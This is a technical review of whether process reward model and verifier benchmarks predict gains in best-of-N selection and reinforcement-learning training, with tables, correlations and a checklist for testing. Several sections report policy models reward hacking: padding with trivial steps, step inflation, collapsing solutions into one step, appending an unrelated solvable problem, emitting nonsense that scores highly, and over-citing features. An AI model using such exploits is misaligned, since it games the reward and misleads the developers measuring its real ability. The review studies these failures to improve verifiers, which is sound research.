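Policy training is the hardest test of a verifier because the solutions change as the policy learns. Suppose a PRM gives a perfect score to a certain kind of nonsense, which the policy model writes once in 1,000 solutions. In best-of-8, this could affect at most 0.8% of problems. In training, each nonsensical solution receives a high advantage, which makes later ones more likely. If every update raised the odds by 5%, nonsense would make up half of all solutions after about 140 updates. A benchmark with a few thousand fixed solutions might contain at most three or four examples of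 it.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement for a PRM, "optimization alignment," meaning that true accuracy should rise when training raises the PRM's reward.

### The early evidence

*Math-Shepherd* made step rewards look promising in 2023, but later attempts were less successful. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues added PRM scores to a check of the final answer and found that the policy model could gain reward by repeating simple, correct steps that did nothing to solve the problem. To prevent this, they capped the step rewards or used the differences between neighbouring steps' rewards, so that extra steps no longer increased the total reward.

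DeepSeek's January 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 listed PRMs among the team's unsuccessful attempts. It gave three reasons: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether a given step is correct, and a learned PRM is prone to reward hacking, while retraining it complicates the whole process. R1's success with simple answer checks persuaded many developers to do without PRMs.

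Later in 2025, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues introduced a method called PURE in *Stop Summation*. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow it, so a long run of good steps can outweigh a fatal error. PURE uses the minimum of those rewards instead. For the flawed pencil solution, with scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.04, 0.71 and 0.35, the sum is 3.07 and would rise with every harmless sentence added at the end, while the minimum would stay at 0.04. Cheng and colleagues found that training with the sum quickly collapsed, while training with the minimum was much more stable.

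These results concern the reward formula, which can ruin a training run even when the PRM judges most steps correctly. None of them tests whether a better benchmark score leads to a better policy.

### Five verifiers on PRIME

*PRIME* comes closest to a direct test. (The benchmark is unrelated to an earlier training method of the same name.) It contains 2,530 solutions to university-level problems in mathematics, science and engineering. For each, the verifier receives the problem, the solution and the correct final answer, and must decide whether the solution's final answer is right and whether the reasoning soundly leads to it. Eighteen experts labelled the solutions, and the headline accuracy is the share on which the verifier's combined verdict matches theirs.

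The benchmark is designed to catch "lucky guesses", or right answers from faulty reasoning. For example, one solution calculates the area of a circle of radius 2 with the formula for circumference and gets 2π × 2 = 4π, which happens to be correct. The team found such guesses in 17% of an initial sample of model solutions.

They then used five verifiers to compute rewards for policy training. A solution received a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and the verifier judged the reasoning sound, and 0 otherwise. They trained two policy models, Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, for 300 steps with each verifier. The last two columns show the trained policies' average accuracy on seven test sets.

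| Verifier | PRIME accuracy | Lucky guesses caught | 8B policy | 14B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.6 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.7 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 29.4 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 22.1 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 73.3 | 4.7 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| No training | – | – | 17.1 | 24.8 |

The squared correlation (R²) between PRIME accuracy and policy accuracy is 0.937 for the 8B policy and 0.920 for the 14B policy. The two measures also rank the verifiers in the same order, except that the two Qwen verifiers are reversed by 0.06 points with the 14B policy.

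With only five models, however, even such high R² values are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to almost 1 for the 8B policy and from 0.25 to 0.99 for the 14B policy. The team also chose the five models to cover a range of ability, which makes a high correlation more likely. Four of them come from two families, with a smaller and a larger model from each, so many other tests of general ability would probably rank them similarly.

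A developer usually has to choose between verifiers that are closer together. On the fitted lines, each extra point of PRIME accuracy goes with 1.0 more points for the 8B policy and 0.7 for the 14B policy, but the results scatter around the lines by about a point. If these lines were exactly right, PRIME would correctly order two verifiers one point apart about three times in four, and two verifiers three points apart almost every time. Eight of the models on the benchmark score between 85% and 89%, above the range the training runs covered.

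The team also trained both policies with Math-Verify, a program that compares final answers by fixed rules, but left it out of the correlation. Its PRIME accuracy is only 65.9%, yet the 8B policy trained with it reached 35.0%, more than with CompassVerifier or Qwen3-4B. Including it as a sixth point lowers R² to 0.59 for the 8B policy and 0.85 for the 14B policy. Leaving it out is defensible because it does not judge reasoning, but developers often use such programs, and they would have expected a much worse result from its benchmark score.

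There is some evidence that judging the reasoning matters. R² falls to 0.55 for the 8B policy and 0.44 for the 14B policy when the only predictor is the five verifiers' accuracy on final answers. Most of the fall comes from CompassVerifier, which is good at comparing answers but misses nearly all lucky guesses. Policies trained with GPT-OSS-120B judging only the answers averaged 37.1% accuracy for the 8B policy and 43.2% for the 14B policy, compared with 41.7% and 47.1% when it also judged the reasoning. But on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, the 14B policy did 9.7 points worse when the verifier also judged the reasoning.

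Unlike ProcessBench, PRIME gives the verifier the correct answer and accepts a correct rejection even if the verifier identifies the wrong step as the error. It also leaves out solutions on which GPT-OSS-120B gave the same verdict in all eight trials, so its cases are unusually hard to judge. The correlation supports choosing verifiers by how well they judge complete solutions. It provides little evidence on whether to choose them by how well they locate the first error, and none of the five verifiers is a trained PRM that scores steps.

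### A higher ProcessBench score and a weaker policy

*ScalePRM* includes trained PRMs with ProcessBench scores. It compares three reward models, all trained from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the same judge labels. The first gives only a verdict on the whole solution, the second marks every step as correct or incorrect before its verdict, and the third also writes a reason for each mark. Each model then supplied the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table also shows the result of training with a reward based on checking answers against the known ones.

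| Source of the reward | ProcessBench F1 | Three test sets | Six test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM with written reasons | 65.7 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| PRM without reasons | 67.5 | 34.0 | 44.1 |
| Outcome reward model | – | 33.5 | – |
| Known answers | – | 38.0 | 43.9 |

The PRM without reasons scored 1.8 points higher on ProcessBench than the PRM with reasons, but the policy trained with it was 7.1 points less accurate on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. ProcessBench scores therefore did not predict which of the two PRMs would train the more accurate policy. The outcome reward model has no ProcessBench score to compare.

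This is only one pair of PRMs, and both differences are fairly uncertain. Each ProcessBench score has a standard error of roughly one point, so the PRMs may be equally good at finding errors. The gap between the policies also varies within the paper. The separate results for the same three test sets average 45.1% and 42.1%, a difference of 3.1 points before rounding. On each AIME set, the difference is one problem out of 30. Still, the policy trained with the PRM with written reasons did better on all six test sets, so that PRM's lower benchmark score clearly did not lead to a worse policy.

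The reward formula offers a partial explanation. In these runs, the reward depended only on the PRM's final yes-or-no verdict, not on its marks for individual steps. A PRM could therefore lose points on ProcessBench for picking the wrong step without making training any worse, as long as its verdict was right.

The team also tried three ways of using the step marks from the PRM that writes reasons. The policies' results differed, even though the PRM's ProcessBench score was the same in every case.

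| Reward formula | Accuracy on the three test sets |
|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.1 |
| Final verdict, applied only to steps whose marks agree with it | 44.0 |
| 80% final verdict, 20% step rewards | 41.2 |
| 60% final verdict, 40% share of correct steps | Lowest of the four |

The second formula, called selective advantage, avoids rewarding a faulty step in a successful solution or punishing a sound step in a failed one. It gained almost three points over using the final verdict alone, so the marks for individual steps can be useful. But the fourth formula, which also uses those marks, did worse than the final verdict alone.

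The fourth formula failed because the policy models in the experiment raised their reward by breaking simple operations into many tiny steps, which the team calls step inflation. Suppose the PRM rejects the five-step pencil solution but marks four of its steps as correct. The reward is 0.4 × 4/5 = 0.32. If the policy model splits the correct steps into smaller ones, so that 19 of 20 are correct, the reward rises to 0.38 although the answer is still wrong.

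Policy models exploited other reward formulas in different ways. When the program divided step rewards by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into one step. Without strict format rules, they appended an unrelated problem that they could solve, and the PRM scored that problem instead. The reward reached its maximum while test accuracy fell to nearly zero. ProcessBench scores don't measure a verifier's vulnerability to this, because none of the benchmark's solutions are designed to mislead the verifier about which problem it should judge.

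In one control, random rewards left accuracy unchanged at 29.7%, so the gains did not come from further training alone. In another, rewarding agreement with the majority answer among 16 solutions raised accuracy at first, but accuracy collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Rewarding useful steps

Zhou and colleagues tested whether their Prefix Utility Model, which estimates how much a partial solution helps a model succeed, gives a better reward than a PRM trained on step labels. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each verifier, both alone and combined with a check of the final answer. The PQM, from their beam-search comparison, estimates how promising a partial solution is. The figures are averages over 902 problems from four mathematics test sets.

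| Verifier | With an answer check | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | – |
| PRM | 53.6 | 47.9 |
| PQM | 49.2 | 48.8 |
| Prefix Utility Model | 58.1 | 57.2 |

Adding the utility model to the answer check raised accuracy from 55.2% to 58.1%, which is 26 more problems solved. Adding the PRM instead reduced the number solved by 15, and adding the PQM reduced it by 54. A poor verifier can therefore make training worse than using no verifier, even when the reward still includes a reliable answer check.

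The PRM and the PQM, when used alone, improved the policy at first, but then its accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write longer solutions, which earned high process scores without being more accurate. Training with the utility model stayed stable.

The form of the reward probably helped. Zhou and colleagues rewarded each new segment by how much it raised the estimated utility *U* of the solution so far. Over a solution with *K* segments, these rewards add up to

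(*U*₁ − *U*₀) + (*U*₂ − *U*₁) + … + (*U*ₖ − *U*ₖ₋₁) = *U*ₖ − *U*₀

where *k* = *K*. All the intermediate values cancel, so padding that leaves the utility unchanged earns nothing. This resembles the differences that Gao and colleagues had proposed in 2024. But it can't be the whole explanation if the model overrates long solutions, because then *U*ₖ itself rises with length. The quality of the estimates must matter too.

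The utility model was especially useful on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues collected 5,700 problems that the policy model failed in all 16 attempts. An answer check gives almost no guidance on such problems, because every solution in the group usually gets a reward of zero. After 20 training steps, the utility model alone was about 21 points ahead of the answer check, which needed about 5.4 times as many further steps to reach the same level. The value of a good verifier therefore depends on how often the policy model already succeeds, which a step-error benchmark does not measure.

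### Which errors group normalisation removes

GRPO does not use a verifier's scores directly. For a solution with reward *r*, the advantage is

*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Adding the same amount to every score in the group leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by the same positive number. The table shows groups of four solutions, in which A and B are right and C and D are wrong.

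| Verifier | Scores for A, B, C, D | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Harsh but consistent | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Overrates C | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.1 | +0.17, +0.17, +1.22, −1.57 |
| Accepts everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Accepts nearly everything | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.99 | +0.58, −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 |

The harsh verifier gives the same training signal as the exact one. A badly chosen threshold could still lower its ProcessBench score, so the benchmark can penalise a fault that has no effect on training.

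The verifier that overrates C gives the largest reward to a wrong solution, which sends the policy in the wrong direction. Normalising the rewards doesn't help because the error changes their order within the group. When the verifier accepts every solution, the policy learns nothing from the group. If the scores are only nearly equal, dividing by a very small σ can turn a meaningless difference of 0.01 into a strong signal against a correct solution.

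Normalisation can also create errors when it combines steps from different solutions, as the 80/20 formula in *ScalePRM* does. The third step of one solution may cover the same reasoning as the first three steps of another, so their scores are not really comparable.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, provide evidence that training can tolerate large differences in strictness. Their policy model, Qwen3-VL-4B, operates web browsers. At each point in a task it proposes several actions, and a PRM accepts or rejects each of them. One of the PRMs, GPT-5-mini, accepted about half of the actions, while the other, Qwen3-VL-4B itself, accepted more than 70%. The trained policies completed almost the same share of tasks:

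| Source of the reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 27.5% |
| Match with a recorded successful action | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, more lenient | 36.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, stricter | 36.8% |

He and colleagues attribute this to group normalisation, which is probably part of the reason. But a lenient yes-or-no judge doesn't simply add a constant to every score. If a strict PRM accepts only the best of four actions and a lenient one rejects only the worst, they give the same signal for those two actions and opposite signals for the other two. Normalisation cannot remove that disagreement, but it may have averaged out over many thousands of actions, as He and colleagues also suggest.

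The experiment shows that an average score poorly predicts a PRM's usefulness as a reward. Because it compares strictness rather than scores on a step-error benchmark, it does not show whether a benchmark would have predicted the nearly equal results.

### A test with an exact reward

In mathematics, researchers can check the final answer but have no exact measure of whether the reasoning is sound. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can compute the true reward for every response.

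The policy model's task is to explain the decisions made by access rules, which allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features determine each decision. The policy model gets credit for citing those features and loses credit for citing others. The true reward is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

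The team then built deliberately faulty verifiers. The "sufficiency" verifier, for example, checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision. Suppose three features matter and the policy model cites eight, including those three. The verifier gives this answer a perfect score, but its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so the true F1 is 0.55.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two responses, counting ties as half. They also recorded whether each verifier scored responses above their true reward on average (optimistic) or below it (pessimistic). Then they trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each verifier. The true reward was 0.731 at the start. Two values in the last column come from two runs.

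| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outdated copy of the rules | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Random errors, 5% of features | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | 0.308 | 0.641 |
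| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Decision only, ignoring the reasons | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The verifiers that mostly ranked responses correctly did little or no harm, even when their scores were far from the correct values. By the end of training, the outdated rules scored responses 0.31 to 0.38 too low, but the policies trained with them were as good as those trained with the exact reward. The team expected hacking with the language-model judge because it scored responses too high at the start of training. Its low selection error correctly predicted little or no harm.

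Training with the two optimistic verifiers that had high selection errors, recall only and sufficiency, led to reward hacking. Policies cited more and more features, up to 8.6 per explanation. The verifiers' scores approached 1 while the true reward fell below its starting value. Random errors also reduced the true reward, but they gave the policy nothing to exploit.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. Its selection error was the highest, but nearly all responses contained the right decision and received the same score. In 137 of 150 training steps, the group gave no signal at all. Selection error was therefore not enough to predict the damage, and Arunkumar and colleagues added the share of training steps with a usable signal:

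damage ≈ β × *s* × *u*

The formula estimates damage, the true reward lost compared with exact training, as β × *s* × *u*, where *s* is the selection error and *u* is the share of steps in which the scores differ. The fitted constant β is 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, *s* is about 0.21 and *u* is 0.55, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.21 × 0.55, or 0.21, compared with a measured damage of 0.20. For the decision-only verifier, the formula predicts about half of the actual damage.

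The team fitted the formula after seeing the results, and to only 13 runs, so its good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. When they repeated the experiment with other software, a second policy model and different training settings, the sufficiency verifier did much less damage, between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten runs, compared with an average of 0.22 before. They tested several explanations and ruled out most of them. In the new runs, optimistic verifiers again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same selection error, but the size of the difference was very uncertain. The results are therefore useful for predicting the kind of failure to expect, but not its exact size.

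The hack was also hard to see in ordinary test results. On a set of real access rules, the policy trained with the sufficiency verifier had the highest F1 of all the variants, because citing almost every feature happens to work well on those rules. The excess citations did show in its precision, which was tied for the lowest at 0.70.

These findings come from small models on a narrow task, and nobody can compute a comparable exact reward for open-ended mathematical reasoning. But the distinction between selection error and average accuracy probably applies there too, so two PRMs with the same ProcessBench F1 could still produce different training results.

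### Equal accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with similar accuracy at judging which of two chatbot responses is better can produce very different results when used to train a policy. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks: 74.1% and 74.7% on HelpSteer3, 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2, and 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE-Preference. Each then supplied the reward for training Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

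Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' written reasons. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons behind correct choices matched a reference explanation. RRM-32B had unsound reasons for 37% to 62% of its correct choices, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might rightly prefer a sympathetic response but cite the response's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained with such a judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

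The explanation is plausible, but two judges are too few to establish it, and they also differ in size and training. Both judges compare complete responses and do not look for wrong steps. The result is mainly a reason for caution with step-error benchmarks, because judges with equal accuracy, even across three benchmarks, may still differ in a way that decides whether training succeeds.

PRMs that are about equally good at selection can also lead to different kinds of reward hacking. Gadetsky and colleagues used their two PRMs, one trained with human labels and one without, as rewards for Qwen2.5-7B. The two had practically tied in best-of-8. With the human-labelled PRM, the policy model learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that still scored highly. The team then trained another PRM by the same procedure, but with labels from the unsupervised PRM. With this one, the policy stopped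 writing nonsense but still hacked the reward by writing the full solution as one long step. Since only the labels had changed, they must have determined which kind of hacking worked.

### Rising reward and falling success

Developers can detect some failures only if they keep measuring real success during training. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to do household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The PRM had learned from 10,000 earlier attempts by the policy model. The success rate started falling after 400 training steps and dropped from 82% to 70%, while the PRM's reward on validation tasks kept rising.

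To detect the problem without measuring success, Choudhury trained several PRMs on different parts of the data and looked for disagreement among their scores. This did not work because all the scores kept rising together. The PRMs evidently shared the same weakness, so a second PRM trained on similar data may give false reassurance.

It helped to retrain the PRM on attempts by the improved policy and then continue policy training. Over three such rounds, the success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. This retraining makes a benchmark score harder to use, because a score for the first version of the PRM may not apply to the third.

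Scores on mathematics benchmarks may also predict poorly how well a PRM works as a reward for other tasks. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested general PRMs on data analysis, where a language model writes and runs code. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scores 78.3 on ProcessBench, did no better than majority voting at choosing among solutions. General PRMs missed errors in code that ran without a warning, such as a map missing the zone it was supposed to show. They also gave low scores to harmless exploration, such as guessing a column name and correcting it after an error message.

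Used as a reward, such a PRM could teach the policy model to stop exploring and to write code that merely runs. Qiu and colleagues therefore built a PRM that can run code to check a step and treats correctable mistakes as neutral. Policies trained with it reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of data-analysis questions, and outperformed policies trained only on final results.

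## How to test whether a benchmark predicts gains for a given system

Before relying on benchmark scores to choose a verifier, a developer can test whether they predict gains in the system at hand. The procedure has seven steps, which also work as a checklist for judging a published correlation:

1. Fix the use, the policy model and the budget, for example best-of-8 with one particular 7B model.
2. Choose verifiers with widely different benchmark scores but the same base model and size.
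3. Look for overlap between the verifiers' training data, the benchmark and the problems that will measure the gain.
4. Set thresholds and aggregation rules on problems that play no further part in the test.
5. Give every verifier the same problems and, in best-of-N, the same sampled solutions. Measure each verifier's gain over majority voting.
6. Compute the rank correlation between benchmark score and gain, with a 95% interval.
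7. Repeat the test with another policy model.

Most published comparisons hold the policy model and the budget fixed. Few hold the base model fixed, and those include only a handful of verifiers.

### Base model and size

A strong base model helps a PRM find wrong steps, but it also helps the PRM recognise right answers without checking the steps. In a mixed collection of PRMs, benchmark scores and gains can therefore rise together even if better error detection contributes nothing to the gains.

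Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team list both measures for six PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, all tested in best-of-8 with the same policy model, so their results allow a rough check. The last column gives the squared difference between the two ranks.

| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Rank | Best-of-8 accuracy | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered (the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 73.5 | 1 | 67.6 | 1 | 0 |
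| Human (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 2 | 64.9 | 4 | 4 |
| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 3 | 65.3 | 3 | 0 |
| Undisclosed (Skywork-PRM-7B) | 42.1 | 4 | 64.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's own data | 40.1 | 5 | 65.9 | 2 | 9 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 28.9 | 6 | 64.3 | 6 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (6 × 35) = 0.60

The released PRM ranks first on both measures. Leaving it out keeps the sum at 14 but reduces the number of PRMs to five:

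ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (5 × 24) = 0.30

The correlation was 0.53 across all eleven PRMs in the Qwen comparison and 0.60 among the six that share a base model, so holding the base model fixed doesn't remove it. But six PRMs are too few to establish much. The 95% interval for the 0.60 runs from −0.44 to 0.95, and leaving out one PRM at a time gives correlations from 0.30 to 0.90.

A PRM's size may matter more than its benchmark score. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues used three PRMs to guide a greedy search, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy model and eight candidates per step. Accuracy was 62.2% with Skywork-PRM-7B, 63.5% with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 66.6% with the 72B version, against 62.5% for majority voting. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's F1 was 31.4 points higher than Skywork-PRM-7B's, but its search accuracy was only 1.3 points higher. The 72B version improved on the 7B version by only 4.8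 points of F1 but by 3.1 points of accuracy, and the obvious explanation is that it is ten times larger.

The result for the team's 72B outcome reward model supports this reading. That model also beat the 7B PRM in best-of-64, by 60.5% to 56.1%, despite its much lower F1.

If verifiers of one size are not available, a partial correlation can adjust for size. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between benchmark score and gain, *r*₂ the one between benchmark score and size, and *r*₃ the one between gain and size. The adjusted correlation is

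(*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²))

With *r*₁ = 0.6 and the other two correlations at 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.22. This adjustment is very imprecise with ten verifiers, so it may be safer to compare only pairs that share a base model and count how often the verifier with the higher benchmark score also gives the larger gain.

Mixing base models can also hide a relationship. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) trained PRMs with and without extra data from planning puzzles, where a program can grade every step exactly. They report scores for ten PRMs on ProcessBench and on MR-BEN, which they use to test error detection. Eight of the PRMs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and two from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The published averages give a rank correlation between ProcessBench and the non-mathematical part of MR-BEN of 0.75 for all ten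 PRMs and 0.90 for the eight Qwen-based ones. One of the Llama-based PRMs ranked sixth on ProcessBench but first on the non-mathematical part of MR-BEN.

This compares two tests of error detection and does not measure a gain. But the PRMs that Pisano and Navigli released would suit step 2, because some differ only in whether their training data includes the added puzzles. For instance, adding the puzzles to the Math-Shepherd training data raised the ProcessBench score from 30.4 to 44.0.

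When a verifier is used to train a policy, its base model should also match the policy model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model derived from Llama 3.1. Reward models from the same lineage, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, produced about equally good policies as long as their training prompts resembled those used in policy training. Reward models built on Llama's own instruction-tuned version often failed to improve the policy, even when their benchmark scores were among the highest. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the reward model as it is.

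### Overlapping problems

A PRM can score well on a benchmark partly because its training data overlaps with the benchmark. Song and colleagues built PRMBench from correct solutions in both the training and test parts of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on PRM800K may have learned from the unaltered versions. Pisano and Navigli leave all PRMs trained on PRM800K out of their PRMBench results. ProcessBench has a similar problem, because PRM800K includes some of the MATH test problems that ProcessBench uses. Pisano and Navigli removed those problems before training, and Zhang and colleagues also removed duplicates of test problems from PRM800K.

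It is unclear how much a PRM's score rises when its training data overlaps with the benchmark. Song and colleagues tested three PRMs based on the mathematical model Llemma-7B. The one trained on PRM800K scored 52.0 on PRMBench and the other two scored 50.5 and 50.3, so any advantage was small in that case.

The benchmark can also share problems with the test of the gain. Three of the seven test sets in the Qwen comparison (GSM8K, MATH and OlympiadBench) are also sources for ProcessBench. If a PRM happens to judge those particular problems well, both measures rise, but the benefit may not extend to new problems. Splitting the published accuracies of the eleven PRMs gives these correlations with ProcessBench F1:

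| Test sets | All eleven PRMs | Without the two new Qwen PRMs |
|---|---|---|
| Three that ProcessBench also draws on | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| The other four | 0.49 | 0.07 |

Overlap would produce this pattern, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The other four sets also include science questions, which are less like what most of these PRMs were trained on.

The best protection is to measure the gain on problems from the developer's own application, especially ones written after the verifiers were trained. For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unpublished conversations between people and chatbots. They then checked that the prompts did not overlap with twenty common test sets.

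### Thresholds, aggregation rules and the gain

The threshold affects the benchmark score, and the aggregation rule affects the gain. Tuning either on the final test problems makes a verifier look better than it is. For example, suppose five aggregation rules are equally good for a PRM, but each measured accuracy has a random error of 0.5 points. The highest of the five measurements will be about 0.6 points too high on average, which is nearly as large as the full spread among the seven middle-ranked PRMs in the Qwen comparison.

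*Give Up to Get More* (2026), a study of how to divide computing time among problems, uses a sound procedure for thresholds. It sets each reward model's threshold so that a chosen share of incorrect calibration samples passes, then measures true and false acceptances on other problems, and repeats this with 20 random splits. The same method works for aggregation rules. An evaluator can choose each PRM's rule on half of the problems, measure the gain on the other half, and then swap the halves.

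Developers should measure the gain against majority voting, because a benchmark can rank verifiers correctly even when all of them do worse than majority voting. With Qwen's 72B policy model, for example, majority voting reached 70.2% accuracy in best-of-8, and all ten PRMs with 8 billion parameters or fewer scored lower.

For policy training, the natural baseline is a run with the same settings but with an answer check as the only reward. If a language model has to grade the results, it should come from a different family than the model that supplied the reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* points out that using the same family for both makes the test circular.

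Step 5 also requires enough problems to tell the verifiers apart. Suppose two verifiers have different outcomes on a share *q* of the problems, meaning that one picks a right answer and the other a wrong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ in accuracy at the 5% level, the test needs about

*n* = 7.85 × *q* / δ²

problems. The results for *q* = 0.1 are:

| True difference in accuracy | Problems needed |
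|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,850 |
| 2 points | 1,960 |
| 3 points | 870 |
| 4 points | 490 |

MATH-500, the most common test set in recent studies, can reliably separate two verifiers only if they differ by about four points or more. Drawing several sets of N solutions to each problem removes some of the noise, but not the part due to having only 500 problems.

### How many verifiers the test needs

The number of verifiers needed depends on how strong the true correlation is. Fisher's transformation, artanh ρ, turns a correlation into a quantity with a roughly normal error of 1/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is now the number of verifiers. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the 5% level then requires

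*n* = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh ρ)²

The formula gives 29 verifiers for ρ = 0.5 (artanh ρ = 0.549), 10 for ρ = 0.8 (artanh ρ = 1.099), and 85 for a weak correlation of 0.3. Spearman's correlation has a slightly larger error than the formula assumes, so a moderate correlation requires one or two more verifiers.

Most published comparisons are much smaller. The last two columns show each comparison's chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 or 0.8, though the formula is only approximate for the smallest.

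| Comparison | Verifiers | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME, policy training | 5 | 12% | 34% |
| Jia and colleagues, best-of-N | 6 | 16% | 48% |
| Song and colleagues, main comparison | 7 | 20% | 59% |
| Zhang and colleagues, best-of-8 | 11 | 34% | 87% |
| Malik and colleagues, policy training | 17 | 54% | 98% |
| Malik and colleagues, best-of-N | 113 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

With eleven PRMs, a correlation is significant only if it is at least 0.618. If the true correlation is 0.5, studies of this size will usually miss it, and any significant estimate will be too high. Their null results are therefore weak evidence against a correlation.

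Measurement error increases the number of verifiers needed. The Qwen team and Ding et al. each measured best-of-8 accuracy for the same eight PRMs, and their results had a rank correlation of 0.71. If this is typical, an observed correlation will be about √0.71, or 0.84, times the true one. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.5 and require 29 verifiers instead of 20. The two teams used partly different test sets and aggregation rules, so the correlation should shrink less within one well-run study.

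Few developers have 29 verifiers with the same base model, but they can make more by varying the training. Jia and colleagues trained PRMs with 20 values of one setting, all from the same base model and data, to find the value with the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. If they had also measured the gain from each PRM, they would have had a larger same-base comparison than any described so far. PRMs made this way differ only in that setting, so it would be better to vary the labels and the training objective too.

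A report of the correlation should show how much it depends on any single verifier. *Give Up to Get More* does this well for a different correlation, measured across eleven combinations of model and task. It gives a Spearman correlation of −0.92, with a 95% interval from −0.97 to −0.58 and a range of −0.95 to −0.89 when any one combination is left out. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which recomputes the correlation many times, each time on eleven combinations drawn at random from the original eleven with repeats allowed. A test of verifiers should also redraw the problems, because they are a sample too.

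### Another policy model, and a newer one

Testing with a second policy model can change the result considerably, as Ding and colleagues found with Qwen and Llama solutions. The correlation also varies within the Qwen family. Four of the six PRMs in the first table were tested in three settings. Their rank correlation with ProcessBench F1 is 1.0 in best-of-8 with the 7B policy model, 0.8 in best-of-64 with the same model on a different mix of tests, and 0.4 in best-of-8 with the 72B model.

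Most of the evidence also comes from old policy models. Jia and colleagues published their comparison in June 2026, but their policy models date from 2023 and 2024. Of the three main best-of-8 comparisons, only Song and colleagues' used a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview from November 2024. *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, from July 2026, covers recent systems and reports that better verification improves best-of-N. However, it evaluates agents that use tools, write code or control robots, and these tasks differ from finding the wrong step in a written solution.

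Verifiers have less room to improve the scores of stronger policy models on the usual tests. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows mathematically that the result of selection depends on both the verifier's errors and how well the policy model's samples cover the right solutions. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, pass@8 exceeded majority voting by 15.2 points on OlympiadBench, but by only 4.9 on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K. If a model already solves 97% of MATH-500, a verifier could help on only 15 problems, which is far too few to rank verifiers. A test with a current model needs problems on which pass@N is well above majority voting.

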